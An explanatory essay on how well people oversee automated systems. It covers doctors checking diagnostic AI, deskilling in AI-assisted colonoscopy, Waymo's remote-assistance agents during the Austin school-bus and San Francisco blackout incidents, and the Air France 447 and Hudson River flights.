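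When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which two tasks show the contrast. The AI was 73% accurate on both.

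| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. In the hotel review task, they changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

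In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors will be able to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones if the AI diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the doctors 80%.

If we again assume that the AI and the doctor make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree on 260 of 1,000 cases with two possible answers. The AI will be right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80. A doctor who overrides the AI at every disagreement lowers accuracy from the AI's 90% to their own 80%. A doctor who overrides only in the 50 cases where they feel surest raises accuracy to 92% if they are right in 35 of them, but lowers it to 89% if they are right in only 20. Overriding helps only when the doctor is right more often than the AI in the cases they choose to override.

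The same condition can be written in terms of the catch rate. If *A* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the doctor overrides, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the doctor overrides by mistake, then

combined accuracy = *A* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *A*) × *c*

This exceeds *A* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). An AI that is 90% accurate gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 96% accuracy, the doctor must be more than 24 times as likely.

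In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was 90% accurate and participants were 81% accurate, so they must have rejected between 10% of its right answers (if they caught none of its errors) and 21% (if they caught all of them). Even a participant who caught every error would have had to reject fewer than 11% of the right answers to beat the AI.

Some medical AI systems now have a much bigger lead over doctors than that. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and web searches and 22% without, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a set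 of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

If errors were again unrelated, 1,000 of the very hard cases would divide like this:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 299 |
| Only the AI right | 531 |
| Only the doctor right | 61 |
| Both wrong | 109 |

A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would cut accuracy from 83% to 36%. Insisting only when they were right and the AI was wrong would raise it to 89%, but the doctor would have to distinguish those 61 cases from the 531 in which they also disagreed with the AI but were wrong. The real number is probably below 61, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too.

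But this calculation probably underrates doctors as supervisors. Those in Microsoft's study worked alone and were not checking an AI's answers. In the study's 2025 version, they could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Checking a diagnosis can be easier than finding one. A generalist who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that it doesn't fit a patient's blood results. A doctor who distrusts the AI can also gather more evidence before accepting or overriding its answer, for example by ordering a test, much as a code reviewer can run the code.

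Generalists are also a weak comparison group because hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, as 박 notes, citing the technology site TechCrunch. The study was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged further research with real patients at a Boston hospital.

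If doctors can't reliably pick the right cases to override, someone could decide in advance which cases or subtasks they handle, as some breast-screening programmes have tried. Only three of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work beforehand. Those three showed a gain on average, but there was too little evidence to rule out chance.

### Detecting polyps after regular use of AI

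These calculations treat a doctor's unaided accuracy as fixed. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators implies that this accuracy will decline if the machine does most of the work, and people have had the same worry about airline pilots. The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

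Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare how the same 19 doctors performed without it before and after they began using it regularly. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months or so before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

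Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who get used to the software's help become less motivated and less focused without it. But their observational study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from the second period, with and without AI, and 795 from the first. The new patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas.

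The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences between patients, and the reason for the examination was missing for 37% of them. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before its introduction. The doctors may have lost skill and the software made up for only half of the loss, or there may simply have been fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

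A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
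| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards is hard to interpret, because they had gained more than a year of practice and some did few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are consistent with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish data with a drop as small as 11% in the odds of finding an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who had got used to waiting for the software's marker could lose that habit once the marker was gone for good. That would be reassuring about lasting skill, but less so about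 a reviewer who uses AI every day and has to cope when it fails.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the Polish study, think doctors may instead be moving their attention from spotting polyps to other tasks, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

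The letter recommends separately measuring doctors' results with and without AI, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI turned off. Turning it off on randomly chosen days would do both, though patients examined on those days might lose any benefit it brings.

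## Waymo's cars asking people for help

The doctors in these studies had to judge every case, including the many that the AI would have got right without them. Deferral takes less human work, because a person judges only the cases that the machine refers to them. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a version of deferral on public roads. The company grew out of the Google project that gave up on handoffs to a person in the car. Its robotaxis have no safety driver, but they can send questions to a person in an office, sometimes on the other side of the Pacific.

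### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a car that is driving itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where an unusual pattern of cones could mean that the lane shifts or closes. The car sends a question to an agent, who can look through its outside cameras, rewind the video and study a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The software can use or reject the agent's answer, and it does all the steering and braking either way.

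Agents don't watch the cars between questions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond only to requests that a car initiates. Unlike Uber's safety driver, they always have a specific question to answer. But if the software makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty, no agent is watching to catch it.

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents worked in Arizona or Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A response team based in the United States dealt with crashes and the police. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a letter in which Waymo told Congress that only this team could move a stopped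 car remotely.

Some situations still need a person at the scene. During a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it into a parking garage while in contact with the company. Waymo told Axios that the episode lasted under three minutes.

### What the companies refused to disclose

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote assistance worked. All seven refused to say how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much the driving depends on people or what share of the staff's answers are wrong.

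Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how often people can answer its cars' questions. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 168), and Waymo's cars complete more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if agents never paused between questions, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. At 30 seconds per answer, that allows at most three or four answers per ride. The true average is probably much lower, since agents who were always busy could not respond promptly. Waymo also told Markey that its software resolves most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

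Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using agents overseas, who need a local driving licence but not a US one. That worry is reasonable because road rules differ between countries. The office's concern about slow connections is less convincing. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and its report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most remote agents do not drive the cars, though Tesla's can at up to 10 mph. If a stationary car has to wait many seconds for an answer, another quarter of a second makes little difference.

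The companies' letters, which Senator Markey's office published with the report, show how an employer can supervise such work. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work and keep their phones out of reach. Its managers watch agents during shifts and regularly search a database of past sessions for ones the agent could have handled better.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. That leaves people to answer the odder questions, which fits Bainbridge's argument about automation.

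### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

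The safety driver in Tempe failed to correct the car's mistake. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, then started moving again because of the person's answer.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. The typical delay from Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Seeing other vehicles pass the bus may have misled the agent, but that is a guess.

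All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Motional gave the example of an object in the car's planned path, which the software can detect for itself. Software is least able to check advice about things it can't judge confidently. The car asked about the signals on a school bus because its software was unsure about them, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

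A wrong "no" was also the more serious mistake, because it could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. A company could require a second agent to confirm any "no" to this question, but that would help only if the two agents tended to make different mistakes.

Waymo had previously blamed a remote assistant's wrong prompt when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024, according to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026).

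Agents are not to blame for the whole school-bus problem, however. Austin's school district reported multiple incidents from the start of the school year, and NTSB describes a question to an agent in only one of them. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025. In December, a month before the agent's wrong answer, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed this update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

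Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo should have taken its cars off the road at school-bus times, as the district asked. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record around school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. The estimate does not follow from the 12 January incident, in which five other vehicles passed the same bus, but human drivers vastly outnumber Waymos in Austin.

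Koopman also points out that the Austin cases became known mainly because the district's buses have cameras that record such violations. In Atlanta, reports depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. He suggests that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses, so that neither the software nor the agents would have had to make a difficult judgement.

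### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across major routes. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and takes its turn. In some cases, the car sends a request to a human agent to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction until somebody answers.

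The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's Public Utilities Commission that there was no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

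Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car eventually continued by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Fortune reported that a resident described five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home.

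Nothing suggests that the agents gave bad answers that evening. There were too few of them for the number of questions.

Suppose, for illustration, that each answer takes 30 seconds. Then 70 agents can answer 140 questions a minute, and 3,000 cars can each ask about one question every 21 minutes (3,000 ÷ 140) before a backlog forms. If each answer takes two minutes, each car can ask only about one question every 86 minutes.

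On an ordinary day, a capacity of 140 questions a minute could be plenty. If each of the 3,000 cars asked one question an hour, independently of the others, the agents would receive an average of 50 questions a minute and almost never more than 75.

If 829 cars were in a blackout and all 70 agents worked only for them, the agents could answer each car once every 5.9 minutes (829 cars ÷ 140 answers per minute). A car that needed an answer after every three minutes of driving would have to stand still for the other 2.9 minutes.

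| Driving time between questions | Time stationary per question | Cars stationary at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | about 40 |
| 5 minutes | 55 seconds | about 130 |
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes 55 seconds | about 410 |
| 1 minute | 4 minutes 55 seconds | about 690 |

The table shows how abruptly the delay grows once the agents are fully occupied. Cutting the driving time from ten minutes to five adds only 25 seconds to each stop, but cutting it from five minutes to three adds two minutes. These figures are not estimates of what happened in San Francisco, because Waymo has not published how many agents it had that evening or how long they took to answer.

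The calculation is also generous to Waymo, because it assumes that all the agents serve one city and ignores the traffic that stationary cars hold up. Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith has also seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warns that they could make delays compound beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

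### Why so many cars ask at once

The ordinary-day calculation assumes that the cars' questions are unrelated. That is roughly true of badly placed cones, which affect only the few cars that pass them. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars encounter the same unusual sight. Because they run much the same software, they tend to need help with the same things, so their questions arrive together.

Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic signals, but every ordinary car has its own driver to decide what to do. Waymo has one person to help every 43 cars, which works only if most of the cars don't need help at the same time. Insurers have a similar problem with earthquakes. They can pay for the few houses that burn down in a normal year, but after a single earthquake, every customer in a city may file a claim.

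Waymo could employ more agents. It would need about 118 for San Francisco alone to prevent a backlog (the three-minute row of the table), and many of them would have little to do on a normal day. It would also have to keep hiring as the fleet grew. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 cars, so it would need about 105 agents on duty just to keep the same ratio of agents to cars as in February.

According to Fortune, Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stationary robotaxis could block the roads. Smith adds that a power cut could also bring down wireless communications, leaving the cars unable to ask for help.

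Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in cars' questions about dead traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also tell cars that an area has a blackout, so they need to ask less often. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

This is a sensible fix for dark traffic signals, since the cars had already crossed thousands of them. But it works by removing some of the human checks, and it addresses a problem that Waymo now knows about. The next event that confuses the whole fleet may be one that no one has prepared a label for.

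### Closed freeway lanes and police directions

A car at a dark junction can stop while it waits for an answer. Stopping on a freeway would be dangerous, but a car that keeps going at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds.

Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction zones in May 2026, which led to a pause in freeway rides and a recall in June. The company resumed the rides later in the year. Between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall notice. (Potter, whose article appears below, gives 5 November for what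 seems to be the same incident.)

The next day a Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back, usually so workers can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the restrictions and fixes after the May incidents had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

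A second recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo was acting on an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

It is not publicly known whether any of these cars asked an agent for help. The DMV's statements and press accounts of the recalls do not mention remote assistance. If the cars did ask, the agents either gave bad advice or answered too late. If they didn't, the software treated a closed lane as open, and its uncertainty was too low to trigger a request for help. Wilkins quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing" closed lanes, which fits the second explanation better but does not confirm it.

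Each explanation needs a different remedy. Better training or more agents might correct bad or late answers, but neither would help a car that never requests help. The supermarket forecast had the same problem in the lockdown week.

The traffic break is also a small piece of evidence that people cope better than the cars with some unfamiliar situations. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by one soon after moving to California. He saw a police car swerving with its lights on, slowed down and stayed behind it, understanding what the officer wanted without needing to know the manoeuvre's name. An agent watching the Waymo's cameras would very likely have understood too, but agents see the road only when a car sends a question.

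Waymo's immediate response was to take its driverless cars off freeways and go back to testing there with trained specialists supervising from behind the wheel, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By late November it was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

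New California rules take a similar approach to emergencies by setting up temporary zones that driverless cars must not enter, and must leave if already inside. The rules also introduce standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A no-entry zone has the advantage of not depending on a car detecting that something is wrong.

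### Waymo's safety record and the open investigations

Waymo defends itself mainly by citing its safety record, saying its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. It presents remote assistance as advice to a car that remains responsible for its own driving. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, also thinks people should treat the partnership between cars and remote staff as normal.

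Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, accepts that robotaxis will have remote assistants and asks whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. Waymo's crash figures are direct evidence on this question because they cover both, including any mistakes the assistants make. If the figures are right, the car and assistant together do much better than human drivers in ordinary traffic.

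But crash statistics cannot show how much the agents contribute. They leave out cars that pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone or drive through an empty construction zone. To judge the agents, an outsider would need to know how many questions they receive, how many answers are wrong, and how often the software rejects a wrong one. Waymo probably has much of this information, but all seven companies withheld the number of questions from Markey.

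Waymo classifies its system as Level 4, which means that it should reach a safe stop without human help. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the better label if a car pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an agent, in a way that a human driver would not. The behaviour matters more than the label. A car that cannot move until someone answers depends on that person, even if it can reject the answer, and this weakens the claim that the agents only give advice.

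In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the 2025 recall over school buses had failed. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents, including the agent's wrong answer. When that investigation began, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Both agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has separately urged federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

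## Pilots taking over in emergencies nobody had trained for

A Waymo car that needs human guidance can usually stop and wait for it, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. When its autopilot can no longer handle the situation, the pilots have to fly the aircraft immediately, even if they don't yet know what has gone wrong. In 2009, two crews had to do this in situations they had never practised. All 228 people on the first aircraft died, and all 155 on the second survived.

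### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots. The less experienced one was the "pilot flying", and the other monitored him. Ice crystals then blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure its speed through the air. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

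| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
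| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Normally, the A330's computers override any command that would cause a stall, but without reliable airspeed readings they switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacked this protection.

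The loss of speed readings did not by itself put the aircraft in danger. When BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its height and nose angle changed little. On the actual flight, the pilot pulled back on the controls, which made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lose speed. All the speed displays were working again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

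The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated measurements of the wing's angle as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning again.

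The pilots never said that they were stalling. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, and taken the shaking caused by the stall as a sign of excessive speed. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on his display, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that he should climb. The computers had detected that the measured airspeeds disagreed, but they showed the crew only a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

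### What the Air France crew had practised

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous 15 months. But that exercise was set shortly after take-off, with no alarms and the flight controls in their normal mode. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they were expecting the stall warning. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where a much smaller change in the wing's angle sets off the warning.

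Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which was fairly simple. It required the crew to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director, and set the nose angle and thrust to known values that keep the aircraft level.

Earlier crews had met the same fault. BEA studied 13 cases on A330s and the closely related A340, and in all of them the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. The crews kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents. Yet there was no sign that any crew had followed the procedure, and four had not recognised the problem as unreliable speed readings.

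These cases are the best evidence that people could handle this failure, and they also help explain why nobody fixed the training. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up, and replacements had reached Air France six days before the crash. But they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. Since the flights had ended well, they overlooked that crews were not using the procedure.

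Like the crew of Air France 447, many earlier crews had doubted the stall warning, and BEA thought other pilots could well ignore the first brief warnings as this crew did. In a similar incident in 2003, the pilots of a TAM flight also pulled up sharply when the autopilot disconnected. But they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

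### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The plane was 2,818 feet above the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. Five people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

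Sullenberger took over the controls from the first officer, who tried to restart the engines. Sullenberger also started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before reaching that step in the checklist. This maintained electrical power and kept the flight controls in their normal mode, so the aircraft still had the stall protection that Air France 447 lost. The checklist was meant for a failure above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time for only about a third of it.

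The captain first turned back towards LaGuardia and asked about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey before choosing the river. To test that choice, the NTSB had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. When they turned towards an airport immediately after the bird strike, they landed successfully in about half the attempts. In one attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and did not reach the runway. The pilots who turned immediately already knew that the engines would not recover, but Sullenberger had to find that out. A failed attempt would have crashed the plane in a densely populated city, so the river was the better choice even if a runway was just within reach.

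This crew had not been trained for its emergency either. In its statement of probable cause, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the NTSB lists the industry's lack of training in landing on water among the reasons for the fuselage damage. It also says that the captain was so overloaded that he had difficulty holding his intended speed on the final approach. The crew's decisions helped people survive, but so did daylight and nearby rescuers. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*, notes that the investigators agreed with the public that fortunate circumstances had played a part.

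### Why one crew coped

| | Air France 447 | US Airways 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Speed measurement | Thrust in both engines |
| Did the crew understand it? | They noticed the lost speeds but never identified the stall | Yes, almost immediately |
| What they were doing | Monitoring the autopilot in cruise, with the captain resting | Climbing after take-off, with both pilots busy |
| What they had to do | Hold the aircraft level, and later lower the nose | Glide down and touch down gently |
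| Stall protection | Lost | Kept |

Sullenberger's crew had a harder physical problem than the Air France copilots, but a much easier diagnosis. Once both engines had failed, the aircraft was going to come down, and the crew mainly had to decide where. The Air France copilots had working engines and plenty of height, but they had to work out which instruments were correct.

The difference in engagement is less clear-cut. The Air France copilots were awake and had just changed course to avoid bad weather, but the autopilot was flying the aircraft, and its disconnection surprised them. The pilot flying took control within seconds but responded wrongly, so the difficulty was not takeover time, which matters so much in cars.

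Ordinary flying skill also helped one crew more than the other. Landing on water without engines is unusual, but it draws on the judgement of speed and height that a captain uses in every landing. Familiar habits can be dangerous at high altitude. The recommended response to a stall warning near the ground at that time included full thrust and a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees up. BEA suggests the Air France pilot may have remembered that figure and applied it at 37,000 feet, where the engines had too little spare thrust for it to work.

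If so, he applied a rule outside the conditions in which he had learned it, which is a mistake people worry about machines making. A situation that is new to the machine may be new to the person too. Pilots left high-altitude flying to the autopilot, so they had no practice at it when the autopilot stopped. This is an extreme case of what Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Sensible people may still do better than a machine in a strange situation, as the 13 earlier crews did, but an employer can't assume this just because they are people.

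Two flights can't show how much each difference mattered. People remember them because of how they ended, and they differed in almost everything else.

### Which flying skills fade

A controlled study gives a better idea of how automation affects pilots' abilities. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three levels of automation. In the first, the automatic systems flew the aircraft. In the second, the pilots flew by hand with the computer's guidance, and in the third they flew by hand without it, using the basic instruments. The researchers counted significant errors in speed, altitude and course.

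The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep it up to date, and that he saw the more worrying problems there.

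Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these mental skills better if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation. This implies that approving a machine's work can give people practice if they keep working out what should happen next.

The study does not fully explain Air France 447. Its sample of sixteen pilots was small, and they knew that the researchers were testing their flying, so they faced no sudden shock. The study also concerns skills that pilots once had, but the Air France copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

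### Training for surprise

After the crash, Air France gave its crews an extra simulator session on unreliable speeds, which included the cruise phase, high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall with the warning sounding. Airbus recommended similar high-altitude sessions to airlines. BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration produced guidance on stall training that included practice in being startled.

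This should help the next crew whose speed sensors ice up, but, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even for known faults, simulator exercises tend to follow familiar scripts, so pilots know roughly what is coming. BEA therefore recommended adding surprise to the scenarios and making sure pilots understood the physics of flight. A pilot who knew that a steep climb at that height would quickly slow the aircraft would have had a reason to lower the nose, even without knowing which sensor had failed.

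BEA also asked regulators to consider three cockpit changes: a display of the wing's angle to the air, a specific alert when the computers detect a fault like this one, and a stall warning that keeps working at very low measured speeds. These changes matter at least as much as the training, because the copilots had full control of the aircraft but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Some of the information they needed was in the computers.

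### Flying with fewer pilots

Large airliners now need at least two pilots. EASA has studied two ways to relax this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight.

The industry argues that cockpit technology keeps improving and that more automation could make flying safer and more efficient. EASA cited those possible gains and the industry's needs as its reasons for the study. Resting one pilot at a time could also reduce the number of pilots needed on long routes. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and opposes the idea, says the aim is to extend the limits on flying hours by giving pilots longer rests on board. Air France 447 carried a third pilot because the flight was so long.

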